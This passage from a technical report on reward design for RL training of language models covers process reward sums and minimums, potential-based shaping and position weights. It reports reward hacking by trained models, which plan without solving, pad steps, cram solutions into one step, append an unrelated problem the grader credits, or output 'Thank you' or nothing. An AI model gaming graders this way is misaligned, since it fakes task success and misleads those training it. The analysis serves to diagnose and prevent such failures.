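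| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.53 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
| Sum from this step on | 2.54 | 1.57 | 0.82 | −0.17 | −1.07 | −0.54 | −1.24 | −0.54 | −0.32 |

The whole solution earns 2.54 although its answer is wrong. Stopping after the three planning steps would earn 2.71, and planning for another three steps with the same scores would earn 5.42. The second row, which sets the size of each update before any baseline is applied, is positive for the planning steps and negative for all the solution steps, including steps 4 and 6, which the grader scored well. The model therefore learns to plan without solving the problem.

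When the per-step rewards were summed, the run collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. Adding a reward for verified correct answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

### Averages and baselines that count steps

Dividing by the number of steps removes the most obvious incentive to write more of them, but a weaker one remains. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tested the reward

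$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{valid format}]\cdot\Big(0.4\,\frac{k}{n}+0.6\,y\Big),$$

where the grader marks $k$ of $n$ steps as correct and $y$ is its verdict on the whole solution, 1 or 0. The model learned to split simple operations into many small steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps at training step 80 and in 39 steps at training step 270, with simple additions spread over several intermediate calculations.

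Padding raises the reward here because easy steps dilute the wrong ones. A solution with one wrong step out of four has a step average of 0.75, and adding 16 trivial correct steps raises it to 0.95. This increases the reward by 0.08, as much as raising the probability of a favourable verdict by 13 percentage points would. Padding can't make a rejected solution score higher than an accepted one, since a rejected solution gets at most 0.4 and an accepted one at least 0.6. But a model that can't get every problem right can still maximise this reward by sacrificing accuracy to add padding. Of the four reward designs that Rahman and colleagues compared, this one produced the lowest test accuracy.

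Another of their designs had the opposite effect, and the model began to pack entire solutions into a single step. This design gives each of the $K$ steps in a solution a reward of $+1/K$ or $-1/K$, subtracts the mean over all steps of all solutions to the problem, and adds the results from each step onward. The subtraction seems a more likely cause than the division by $K$, which Rahman and colleagues blame because one correct step earns 1 while each of ten earns only 0.1. Ten correct steps still add up to 1 before the subtraction. If the mean is 0.2, a correct one-step solution then totals $1-0.2=0.8$, while a correct ten-step solution totals $1-10\times0.2=-1$.

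Cheng and colleagues found the same failure and traced it to the same kind of baseline. When they subtracted the average step reward once per step, responses with more steps lost more reward, and the model ended up writing a single step with a huge number of tokens. A baseline is harmless only if it doesn't depend on what the model does next, but the total subtracted here depended on how many more steps the model wrote. They replaced this baseline with one computed over tokens and divided by the fixed maximum length.

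Step counts can also grow when the reward has no per-step term. Rahman and colleagues kept a token's advantage only when the verdict on its step agreed with the advantage's sign. Without a penalty on the number of steps, solutions kept getting longer, because the grader missed errors in long solutions and so rarely cancelled any advantages. This design reached the highest accuracy in their comparison, 44.0% on three benchmarks, versus 41.1% for a reward that used only the grader's final verdict.

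These failures show up clearly when the designer plots the mean number of steps next to the reward. The number of steps rose with the reward under the step average and fell to one under the per-step baseline. Neither curve proves exploitation, because harder problems can need more steps, so the designer also needs to measure accuracy independently of the grader. In one of Rahman and colleagues' runs without format checks, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps while accuracy on held-out problems fell to almost zero. The model had learned to append an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the grader gave credit for that one. This reward didn't use step scores, so replacing the sum would not have helped.

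### Replacing the sum with the minimum

Cheng and colleagues propose to maximise the lowest step score, $\min(r_1,\dots,r_n)$, in place of the sum. Researchers often use the same rule to choose among finished responses, on the reasoning that one bad step is enough to ruin a proof. In code, they multiply each score by a weight and leave the rest of the trainer unchanged:

$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i .$$

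The weights depend on the scores rather than on position, and almost all the weight falls on the worst step when $T$ is small. At $T=0.1$, the value used in training, the nine-step solution has a weighted total of −0.66, close to its lowest step score of −0.70.

Under this objective, the best response is the one with the highest minimum step reward. Adding steps can't raise the minimum, so padding doesn't help, but leaving steps out can't lower it, so stopping early can increase the score. In the example, stopping after the planning steps raises the minimum from −0.70 to 0.75. The unfinished response therefore still scores higher than the wrong solution, though further planning no longer increases the score.

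The shortest responses are then the safest. When Cheng and colleagues trained on the minimum step reward with no verified answers, the model eventually wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. They attribute this to the grader, which reads from left to right and so scores a harmless step highly even when nothing follows it. The objective also contributes, because a response does well under it as long as no step is bad. From training step 270, the grader's reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Every run that relied on the grader alone eventually showed this pattern.

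Verified answers for about 800 of the 8,000 training problems kept training stable, but the rewards don't guarantee this protection. A model that treats all problems alike gains at most 0.1 per problem on average from being right, so an empty response scored at 0.9 would still beat a correct solution whose weakest step scored 0.75.

The update, unlike the objective, can favor a worse step, because steps after the worst one get a return of zero. Suppose the weakest step so far scored 0.5 and the model is about to write the last step. If that step scores 0.6, the minimum stays at 0.5 and the step's return is 0. If it scores 0.4, it becomes the new minimum and its return is 0.4, so the update favors the step that made the solution worse. (At $T=0.1$ the returns are 0.16 and 0.29, which is still the wrong order.) With negative scores the order is right, which may be why the flaw did little visible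 damage. Rewarding each step with the change in the lowest score so far avoids the flaw. The two steps would then earn 0 and −0.1, and the total would still be the minimum.

The minimum clearly prevented the early collapse. Its effect on final accuracy is harder to read, partly because Cheng and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run:

| Average over five benchmarks | Before training | Verified answers only | Minimum only | Minimum and some verified answers |
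|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the minimum only, the published average is 49.3%, but the five published scores average 48.3%, so the gain over verified answers disappears. Almost all of that model's five-point gain from combining the two rewards comes from AMC 2023, a test of 40 problems. The combination also improved the other two models by about three to four points over verified answers alone. Speed is a better argument for step scores, because the runs that used them needed about 30% as many training steps to match the accuracy of verified answers on one benchmark, MATH-500.

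### What differences of scores do for learning

Subtracting neighbouring scores also stops padding. The Delta rule, an early version that Gao and colleagues proposed in 2024, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The return from any step onward is then that step's score plus the outcome reward, so extra steps add nothing. But the step rewards sum to the first step's score, which differs between responses, so the rule isn't potential-based shaping. Because each step's reward also depends on the next step, the usual update doesn't follow the gradient of the total. In effect, it trains each step on its own score, with no credit for later scores.

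Potential-based shaping subtracts in the other direction, the potential after the step minus the potential before it. With γ = 1 and a final potential of zero, the return from step $t$ onward becomes

$$\sum_{k\ge t}\big(r_k+\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\big)=G_t-\Phi(s_t).$$

Valid shaping subtracts a number that the prefix already determines, just as a baseline does. It therefore changes only how noisy the update is, not which action is better on average after a given prefix.

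The difference in noise can be large. Suppose the model answers correctly from a given prefix 90% of the time, earning 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. Without a baseline, the mean squared return, which roughly sets the noise in the update at that prefix, is 0.90. Subtracting a constant 0.5 reduces it to 0.25, and subtracting an accurate potential of 0.9 reduces it to 0.09. A badly wrong potential of 0.1 only reduces it to 0.73, so poor shaping can be noisier than a constant baseline even though it preserves the optimum.

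Standard GRPO gains nothing from valid shaping, because the shaping cancels there, but PPO can gain through its critic. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, point out that if the critic predicts $V-\Phi$ instead of $V$, all prediction errors are the same as without shaping, and so are the advantages built from them. This extends Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initial values to methods with a critic. With a neural critic, adding $\Phi$ to the network's output and leaving the rewards unshaped gives the same training loss as shaping them, because in both cases the network has to learn $G_t-\Phi(s_t)$. The potential helps to the extent that this difference is easier to learn than the full return. The equivalence fails if the trainer rescales rewards during training, as many do, or handles time limits incorrectly.

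A prediction of remaining length can serve as a potential in the same way. Suppose that every token carries a penalty of 0.001 and that Φ is −0.001 times the predicted number of tokens still to come. A token that lowers the prediction by one then has a shaped reward of zero, while a token that starts a 200-token detour has a reward of −0.2 at once instead of 200 small penalties later. The shaping adds the same amount to every response's total, so the incentive to be brief still comes entirely from the per-token penalty, and the potential only moves that penalty earlier, to the token that caused the extra length.

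Shaping has its strongest effect when training counts rewards only a few steps ahead. With a window of $m$ steps, the credit for step $t$ is the reward inside the window plus $\Phi(s_{t+m})-\Phi(s_t)$. The term $\Phi(s_{t+m})$ no longer cancels and stands in for all reward after the window. This gives useful credit with little noise if Φ is accurate. Otherwise, training favours actions that lead to prefixes with inflated potentials, and the theorem doesn't rule this out because it assumes that training maximises the full return.

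### Turn credits from the predictability of the answer

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use such a window to train search agents that make up to 60 tool calls before answering. Their potential measures how predictable the correct answer has become. After each call, a frozen copy of the starting model computes the average log-probability per token of the correct answer, given the transcript so far. Let $d_k$ be minus this average after $k$ calls, plus 0.1. The potential and the basic credit for the next call are

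$$V_k=\log\frac{d_0}{d_k},\qquad \delta_k=V_{k+1}-V_k=\log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}} .$$

A call that halves the gap $d$ earns a reward of 0.69, whether the gap falls from 4 to 2 or from 0.4 to 0.2. A redundant call leaves the gap unchanged, so it earns no reward.

Often a search only lists links, and the answer becomes predictable when the agent opens one of them. Tao and colleagues therefore average over three calls:

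$$c_k=\frac{\delta_k+0.8\,\delta_{k+1}+0.64\,\delta_{k+2}}{2.44}.$$

If a search has a basic credit of 0, the next call opens a page and has a credit of 1, and nothing changes after that, the search gets 0.33 and the page opening gets 0.41. The advantage for a call's tokens is the ordinary GRPO advantage plus 0.2 times $c_k$. The last three calls get a further share of the GRPO advantage, which raises its weight to 1.32 on the last call.

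The method doesn't preserve the optimal policy. Tao and colleagues note that exact telescoping holds only for the basic credits. Even those fail the constant-total test, because they add up to $V_T$, the potential after the last call, and nothing subtracts it when the agent answers. If the gap falls from 3.1 to 0.2 during a run, 2.74 is left over. An agent therefore gains from collecting evidence whether or not it then answers correctly. The window adds a second departure, since a call whose benefit appears four calls later gets no turn credit for it. And because the turn credits have no baseline of their own, training would still push a policy that always answers correctly towards calls that make the answer more predictable.

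This looks like a sensible change of objective for hard search tasks. When all eight runs on a question fail, GRPO's advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them, but the turn credits still differ between a run that found the right document and one that didn't. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of multi-step search over a fixed collection of documents, the method raised accuracy over GRPO from 30.0% to 35.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 36.4% to 42.6% for a 30-billion-parameter one. Average accuracy over that test and three open-web tests rose by 4.5 and 5.6 points, respectively.

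The ablations support the view that the potential helps only as far as it estimates progress well. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 32.4% accuracy with credits from the raw change in log-probability and 35.5% with credits from the log-ratio. Both are differences of a potential, so telescoping can't explain the gap. Window length mattered more. Accuracy peaked at 35.6% with a moderate window and fell to 28.9% with the longest one, below GRPO without any turn credit. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences could be noise.

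### Potentials from other attempts at the same task

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PGPO*, get their potentials from the other runs in the group instead of from a model. Their agents work in simulated households and an online shop, where several attempts at a task often produce the same observation, such as a closed cabinet. The potential of an observation is the average return of all visits to it. An action's credit is the change in potential it causes,

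$$\delta_t=\Phi(\text{next observation})-\Phi(\text{current observation}),$$

and for the last action, the final reward takes the place of the next potential. Zheng and colleagues then standardise these differences among all actions taken from the same observation, multiply them by $\beta(1-p)^{\alpha}$, where $p$ is the share of successful attempts and α and β are settings, and add them to an existing advantage that compares the returns of those actions.

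Standardisation cancels the method's defining step, the subtraction of the current potential. All actions in a comparison start from the same observation, so they share the same current potential, and subtracting the group mean removes it. Only the next potential is left, so the method ranks each action by the average success of runs that reached the observation it leads to, as a critic with a one-step look-ahead would.

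Suppose two runs reach a closed cabinet and both eventually fail. One opens the cabinet, and three of the four runs that saw it open succeeded. The other walks to a spot from which one run in four succeeded. The existing advantage is the same for both actions because both runs ended with a reward of 0. The potentials are 0.75 and 0.25, and standardising gives +1 and −1 if only these two actions are compared. In experiments on the household tasks and the shop, Zheng and colleagues report strong overall performance relative to other group-based methods, with almost no extra training overhead.

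They also say that they use the potentials as a training signal and don't claim that the optimum is unchanged. Several conditions of the theorem fail. A potential includes the return of the run it is used to evaluate, so it depends on what the model does later. Observations are also a poor substitute for prefixes. An agent that sees the closed cabinet while holding a heated mug may be one step from success, while one that still has to find the mug is far from it, yet both visits enter the same average. Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a difference of 0.02 in potential into a full-sized advantage. The factor $(1-p)^{\alpha}$ limits these problems late in training, because it removes the extra credit for tasks on which every attempt succeeds.

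### A claim of invariance that fails the constant-total test

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, do claim that their reward preserves the set of optimal policies. They trained a grader to compare correct solutions by the quality of their reasoning, for instance whether it avoids needless branches and repeated checks. Its score $r_t$ enters the reward only when the answer is correct:

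$$r=r_v\,\big(1-\alpha+\alpha\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(r_t)\big),\qquad \alpha=0.2 .$$

Here $r_v$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so correct answers earn between 0.8 and 1.

The proof presents the bonus as potential-based shaping. The potential of a prefix is the grader's score if the final answer is correct and zero otherwise, and the potential of the bare prompt is zero. The differences between successive potentials sum to the potential of the finished response, but potential-based shaping requires that term to be zero. The error in the general proof is that it subtracts the potential from the value of every state, including the last one, where the response is over and there is no value left to subtract from. The potential also depends on whether the final answer is correct, which cannot be determined from the prefix alone.

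The reward rule is sounder than its proof. Every correct answer earns at least 0.8 and every wrong one earns 0, so if the model can answer a question correctly with certainty, an optimal policy for the new reward does so. It must also choose the correct answers with the highest reasoning score. Policies that always answer correctly but with lower-scoring reasoning were optimal under the original reward but no longer are, so the set of optimal policies shrinks.

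If perfect accuracy is out of reach, a less accurate policy can become optimal. Take one policy that answers 90% of questions correctly with an average sigmoid score of 0.2 on its correct answers, and another that answers 80% correctly with a score of 0.9. Their rewards are

$$0.9\,(0.8+0.2\times0.2)=0.756,\qquad 0.8\,(0.8+0.2\times0.9)=0.784 .$$

A correct answer always earns between 0.8 and 1, so the optimal policy keeps at least 80% of the best achievable accuracy. A smaller α tightens this bound, but it helps less in GRPO, where dividing by the standard deviation cancels α when all responses in a group are correct.

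Zhang and colleagues report gains over training on correctness alone. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 32.5% to 35.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 44.0% to 46.0% for the 7-billion-parameter version and from 20.4% to 24.2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Gains on five science and general reasoning benchmarks were similar. They trained with GRPO, where shaping that meets the theorem's conditions cancels, so such shaping could not have produced these gains. If the bonus helps, it does so by changing which correct solutions the model prefers. That change may well be desirable, but the designer has to justify it as a goal and monitor accuracy rather than rely on a guarantee.

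### An unchanged optimum that is harder to learn

Even valid shaping can make learning worse. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this with small PPO agents that cross a 9-by-9 grid and see only the cells around them. In one task the barrier is a wall with a single opening, and in the other it is lava, which ends the episode with no reward. They compared two valid potentials, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the shortest walkable path. They fixed the conditions and statistical tests before running the experiments, then did 160 runs with ten seeds per condition.

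Both potentials leave the optimal policy essentially unchanged, but on the lava task only the path-based one made agents learn faster than they did without shaping. Agents with the path-based potential also learned faster than those with the straight-line potential. The corrected p-values ranged from 0.007 to 0.0499, so some of these comparisons only just reached significance. In 20 runs with a bonus for every approach to the goal and no penalty for moving away, no agent learned the task.

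The straight-line potential also more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early in training. This can happen because the potential is zero at the end of an episode. Potentials in this study range from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. Halfway along, stepping into lava moves the potential from about −0.5 to 0 and earns +0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about +0.12. The shaping total over the whole episode is the same either way, so lava is never the optimal choice, but an agent whose critic is still untrained responds mainly to the next few rewards, which are higher for lava.

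Some agents with the path-based potential and the smaller field of view got stuck in loops on the wall task and never learned it. One possible reason is the discount factor of 0.99, which leaves a small positive reward of up to 0.01 at every step, even for standing still. This can add up to 3.24 over the 324 steps of a failed episode, compared with about 0.1 in a quick success. Discounting removes this difference from the objective, but not from the individual rewards that PPO processes. When Khabibullaev and Dandekar added a constant to the potential so that standing still earned a small negative reward instead, some agents still got stuck, so the positive reward can't be the whole explanation.

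We can infer little about language models from the sizes of these effects, because their training starts from a trained model instead of random behaviour. The mechanism behind the loops mostly doesn't carry over either, since a prefix never repeats and the small reward at every step vanishes when γ = 1. The problem at the end of an episode does carry over. Suppose the potential is the log-probability of the correct answer, and it is −3 after a poor start. Ending the response there gives a shaping reward of +3, while a good next step that raises the potential to −2.5 gives only +0.5. A trainer with a short look-ahead would teach the model to give up. A potential that grows with progress has the opposite effect. In the example of a search run whose gap falls from 3.1 to 0.2, a valid final step would subtract 2.74 when the agent answers, so a short look-ahead would teach it to postpone answering.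 Leaving that step out, as Tao and colleagues did, avoids the problem but changes the objective.

The grid agents' potential also resembles one based on the correct answer to a training question, which is hidden from the model, because it came from a map that neither the policy nor the critic could see. This doesn't change the optimal policy, because the shaping total still depends only on the starting point. But the critic has to predict returns that include the potential without seeing what the potential was computed from. For a language model trained with PPO, a potential based on the correct answer could therefore supply information the critic lacks and also make its prediction target harder to learn. Varying the field of view in the grid experiments, to test which effect was stronger, made no detectable difference.

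## Choosing weights by experiment: when it is justified and how to check

Designers usually find position weights by trying several schedules and keeping the one that produces the best model. A good result alone doesn't justify the schedule, because the schedule may only have made training easier, and the best of several runs may just be the luckiest. Tuned weights can still be justified if the designer values some positions more than others, if the scores at some positions are less reliable, or if the weights are a temporary aid that the designer removes before training ends.

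### Weights that describe a preference

If users care more about how a response ends than how it begins, the weighted sum is the real objective, and the experiment should measure what users prefer. A designer can show users pairs of responses and ask which is better. In the first example in this report, answer A scored 0.6 more than B on step 1, 0.1 more on step 2 and 0.5 less on step 3, so a preference for B implies that $0.5w_3 > 0.6w_1 + 0.1w_2$. With enough such comparisons, the designer can estimate the relative weights by logistic regression of the choices on the score differences.

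The comparisons can also show that no schedule fits. For example, users who judge two attempts by the better one prefer scores of (4, 0) to (2.5, 2.5), which requires $1.5w_1 > 2.5w_2$. They also prefer (0, 4) to (2.5, 2.5), which requires $1.5w_2 > 2.5w_1$. No positive weights satisfy both conditions.

Benchmark accuracy can't reveal a preference of this kind. A designer who keeps whichever schedule gives the highest final accuracy is using the weights only as a means to that accuracy, so the weights need one of the other two justifications.

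### Weights that discount noisy scores

Suppose a grader estimates the same quantity twice, with an error that has a standard deviation of 0.4 early in the response and 0.1 late in it. If the errors are independent, the average of the two scores has an error of

$$\tfrac12\sqrt{0.4^2+0.1^2}=0.206 .$$

The smallest error comes from weighting each score in proportion to the inverse of its variance, which gives the early score 5.9% of the weight and the late one 94.1%:

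$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1/0.4^2+1/0.1^2}}=0.097 .$$

The late score alone has an error of 0.1, so nearly all of the improvement comes from ignoring the early score. Errors are likely to be correlated when the same grader scores overlapping text, which makes the early score even less useful, and at a correlation of 0.25 the early score's best weight is zero.

This helps only if both scores measure the same thing. If they rate two different steps with true qualities of 0.9 and 0.3, the average quality is 0.6, but the inverse-variance estimate centres on 0.34. Let $D$ be the typical difference in true quality between the two steps. The weight on the early score that best estimates their average is then

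$$w_{\rm early}=\frac{0.5D^2+0.01}{D^2+0.17},$$

which is 6% when $D$ is 0, 21% when it is 0.3 and 36% when it is 0.6. Once $D$ exceeds 0.41, inverse-variance weights do worse than equal ones.

Noise in the grader's scores affects the optimal policy only if the same errors repeat. If the grader makes a new random error each time it scores a response, the errors average out and the optimum under equal weights stays the same. Weights then only make the updates less noisy, as larger groups of responses would. But if the grader makes the same error every time it scores the same response, training will favor the responses that the grader overrates. Suppose the true quality of responses has a standard deviation of 0.1, quality and error both follow normal distributions, and we pick the highest-scoring response from a large sample. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.206, we get on average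 44% of the improvement we would get with a perfect grader. If it has a standard deviation of 0.097, we get 72%.

Early scores seem to be less reliable in practice. Sun, Wang and colleagues (*ReARTeR*, 2025) observed this in a process reward model for question answering with search, and attribute it to greater uncertainty about how the reasoning will continue. They label each training step with the share of five sampled continuations that reach the correct answer. That share has a standard deviation of 0.22 if the true chance of success is 50%, as it might be early on, and 0.10 if it is 95%.

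Their remedy improves the early score instead of giving it less weight. The system simulates up to three further steps and moves the early score towards the later ones:

$$r_t \leftarrow r_t+\alpha\,(r_{t+1}-r_t).$$

This is a weighted average of two estimates of the chance of a correct final answer, so it roughly meets the condition above. Removing the look-ahead lowered accuracy in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 0.4 to 4.4 percentage points. Sun and colleagues used the weighted average to choose between steps while a model answered questions, so these results don't show how well it would work as a reward in reinforcement learning.

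A designer who relies on the noise argument can measure the noise and calculate the weights from it. To measure it, the designer can sample many continuations from each of a few hundred prefixes per position, record how often they succeed, and compare that success rate with the grader's score. If the errors are about the same size at every position, the noise argument does not justify unequal weights.

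### Lower discounts as regularisation

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) analyzes when it helps to give less weight to distant rewards. It considers an agent that estimates from data how its environment behaves and then plans with that estimate. The agent's loss is bounded by the sum of two terms. The first is the loss from neglecting later rewards, which grows as the planning discount factor falls. The second is the loss from errors in the estimate, which shrinks as the discount factor falls, partly because fewer policies can then look optimal, leaving less room for overfitting. With little data, planning with a discount factor below the true one can therefore give a better policy, even when we evaluate that policy with the true discount factor.

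An agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait for a later reward whose size it has to estimate. The true discount factor is 1. If the later reward is 0.8 and the estimate has a standard error of 0.5, the agent wrongly waits 34% of the time when it plans with γ = 1 and 18% of the time with γ = 0.8. If the later reward is 1.1, the agent should wait, and the lower discount factor raises its error rate from 42% to 62%. The lower discount factor therefore helps if waiting is usually a mistake. With a hundred times as much data, the standard error falls to 0.05. Planning with γ = 1 is then almost always right for both rewards, while planning with γ = 0.8 is almost always wrong when the later reward is 1.1. A discount factor that was lowered because data were scarce should therefore move back towards the true value as data accumulate.

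*Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) shows that, for several methods that learn a value function from successive predictions, lowering the discount factor is equivalent to adding an explicit regularisation term to the loss. In the paper's experiments, how much this helped depended strongly on the amount and distribution of the data.

These results apply most directly to PPO, whose critic learns from its own predictions for later steps. They give little support to a weight schedule in GRPO, which has no critic. They also concern distance from the current action, so they support smaller weights on later rewards, whereas noise in early step scores is a reason for smaller weights on early ones. A designer who justifies a schedule by noise therefore has to say which estimate is noisy and at which positions.

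### Weights that do not last until the end

Temporary weights have the simplest justification. If the last phase of training uses the unweighted objective, the weights only have to lead the model to a good starting point for that phase. The method of Behboudian and colleagues, which fades a shaping reward to zero, relies on the same argument.

Zhong and colleagues' weighted process reward fades on its own as the model improves, because they use it only when every valid response to a question fails. They sample four responses per question. If all four are valid and each is correct with probability $p$, they all fail with probability $(1-p)^4$, which is 66% at $p=0.1$, 6% at $p=0.5$ and under 1% at $p=0.7$. A model that always answers correctly never receives the process reward. But the reward doesn't fade on questions the model can't answer, so the weights affect training on those questions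 until the end and can affect other questions through the shared parameters.

The final phase can also fail to undo the effect of the weights. In the first example, with β = 0.1, the weights moved the optimal odds from 7.4 to 1 for answer A to about 33 to 1 for answer B. Removing the weights restores the original odds if the reference model is still the original one. If the designer has replaced the reference model with the weighted policy, the new optimum still favours B by 4.5 to 1. The final phase should therefore use the original reference model.

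The final phase also needs samples of A. At odds of 33 to 1 against A, only about one in five groups of eight responses contains an A, and GRPO can't learn to prefer A from a group without one. If a schedule has pushed the probability of the preferred behaviour close to zero, the final phase may need to be much longer than the designer planned.

If step rewards are kept until the end of training, capping their size can limit the damage. In *BoT-GRPO*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) add a score for each token to the outcome reward. They say these scores fall outside the policy-invariance guarantee, and rely instead on the outcome reward being much larger. In their mathematics experiments, a correct answer earns 3, and step scores range from −1 to 1 with a weight of 0.5. If the average step score could vary over that whole range, a policy could lose up to 33 percentage points of accuracy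 and still have the highest total reward. Their formula also divides each step's score by the number of steps, which reduces the possible loss to about 7 points for a five-step solution. Yang and colleagues call the guarantee from a larger outcome reward weak, and these figures show how much larger that reward has to be for the guarantee to be useful.

### A close look at the sigmoid weights

The "grace period" that Zhong and colleagues want to give the model is a preference about positions. They support it with their ablation on DROP, which gives these accuracies according to the three judge models:

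| Reward | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Trained verifier | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid weights | 69.11% | 72.14% | 70.85% | 70.70% |
| Equal weights | 64.10% | 69.88% | 69.94% | 67.97% |
| No process reward | 66.50% | 70.14% | 68.55% | 68.40% |

Equal weights lose 2.7 points on average, ranging from 0.9 with the trained verifier to 5.0 with Claude. They also did slightly worse than no process reward. If that difference is real, the process reward helps only with the right weights, and the choice of schedule matters more than the decision to score the steps.

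The sigmoid schedule seems too flat to have such a large effect. With scores between 0 and 1, the weighted and plain averages differ by at most 0.031 in a ten-step response and 0.048 in a three-step response. GRPO's division by the standard deviation could enlarge these differences when all the responses in a group have similar scores. Chance could also explain the effect, since each reward was tested with only one seed. On a test set of 2,000 questions, sampling alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about one point, and differences between training runs would add to that.

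The last step further complicates the comparison because its score, unlike the others, is the log-probability of the correct answer. Rising weights therefore increase the share of this kind of measurement as well as the share of late reasoning. The log-probability is also never positive and has no lower limit. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.1%, the score is −6.9, which could pull a properly formatted response below the −1 that a malformed one receives. The average process reward stayed positive during training, so this may have been rare.

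Zhong and colleagues could have tested the grace-period explanation by running the same weights in reverse order, or by raising only the last step's weight. If the reversed weights had worked equally well, the order wouldn't have mattered. If raising only the last step's weight had been enough, the benefit would have come from the answer's probability.

### A first-step weight compared with the spread between seeds

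Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaptR1*, tuned a position weight more thoroughly. They train search agents to skip explicit reasoning where it isn't needed. At each step, the agent either writes out its reasoning or emits a short marker and moves on. An answer that scores at least 0.6 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, earns a bonus of up to 20% of its score. The bonus depends on

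$$s_\lambda=\lambda\,n_1+(1-\lambda)\,n_{\rm later},$$

where $n_1$ is 1 if the agent skipped reasoning at the first step and 0 otherwise, and $n_{\rm later}$ counts the later skips. The main experiments use λ = 0.9, so skipping at the first step counts nine times as much as skipping at a later one.

The weight isn't a preference about cost, because a token saved at the first step is worth the same as a token saved later. Wang and colleagues chose it after noticing that, with λ = 0.5, their agent skipped reasoning at the first two steps on Musique, a set of questions that each require several searches, and reasoned at later steps. They then tried nine values. The last row averages their published scores over all six of their datasets:

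| λ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on Musique | 51.4 | 49.3 | 49.2 | 48.1 | 49.2 | 47.2 | 52.4 | 47.4 | 53.4 |
| Runs that skipped reasoning at step 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Average F1, six datasets | 59.5 | 59.3 | 59.2 | 58.7 | 59.0 | 59.2 | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.9 |

Setting λ = 0.9 gave the best result on Musique but the worst of the nine values on PopQA. On average over the six datasets, the second-best value was 0.1, which puts most of the weight on later steps. The agent's behaviour on Musique didn't change steadily with λ either. It always skipped reasoning at the first step with λ = 0.6 and 0.8, but never with λ = 0.7. A gradual change in the incentive can't explain this, so which behaviour the agent learned probably depended partly on chance.

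Across five seeds with λ = 0.9, F1 on Musique averaged 50.4, with a standard deviation of 2.2. The nine results in the table have the same standard deviation, which suggests that changing the weight made no more difference than changing the seed. The best result in the table is 3.7 points above the table's mean, and the highest of nine random draws with that spread would be about 3.3 points above their mean on average. The 53.4 in the main results is therefore probably a lucky run. Each test set has only 128 questions, which adds to the noise.

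The savings in reasoning are much clearer. Average reasoning length per step fell from 102 tokens to 31 across the six datasets, with no loss of F1. This supports the bonus for skipping, but the case for giving the first step more weight remains weak.

### Early or late positions, depending on the use

The best schedule can also reverse when the use changes. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, train a grader to predict from any prefix of a response whether the final answer will be correct. They label every prefix with the final result alone. They compared equal weights on the prefixes with weights rising as $t/T$ and falling as $1-t/T$, where $T$ is the length of the response. These weights apply to the grader's training loss and don't multiply any rewards.

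| Grader | Test | Late prefixes weighted more | Equal weights | Early prefixes weighted more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Choosing the best response | 46.5 | 45.2 | 43.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Choosing the best response | 15.3 | 14.3 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Finding the first error | 37.2 | 39.1 | 40.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Finding the first error | 32.4 | 34.0 | 35.3 |

Late weights were best for choosing among finished responses, and early weights for finding errors in the reasoning. The differences are small but have the same direction in both models. A designer who tuned the grader's weights on the first task would have picked the worst of the three schedules for the second. Gao and colleagues keep equal weights as the default because these weights do reasonably well on both tasks.

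Even if the grader could fit every prefix perfectly, these positive weights would change what it learns to predict, because they depend on the response's final length. In distillation, by contrast, positive weights make no difference if the student can match the teacher. Suppose that half the continuations of a 50-token prefix are correct and end at 100 tokens, while the rest are wrong and end at 200. The true chance of success is 50%. Ignoring the margin added to the loss, the best prediction under equal weights is 67%, because each response's loss is divided by its length. It is 80% with late weights and 57% with early ones. If wrong responses tend to be longer, late weights make the grader too optimistic about early prefixes.

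### Running the comparison

The first step is to work out on paper whether the weights change the ranking. If they do, the schedule needs a justification as a preference or as a correction for noise. If they don't, the schedule may still speed up learning, and the experiment only has to test whether it does.

The main result should be the score on the unweighted objective, or on an independent check of what the designer wants, such as the share of correct answers. The weighted return can't serve as the standard because it favours the schedule that defines it. The following runs separate the possible reasons for an improvement:

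| Run | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| No step rewards | Do the step rewards help at all? |
| Equal weights with the same average | Does the shape of the schedule matter? |
| Tuned schedule | How well does the proposed design work? |
| Reversed schedule | Does it matter which end has the larger weights? |
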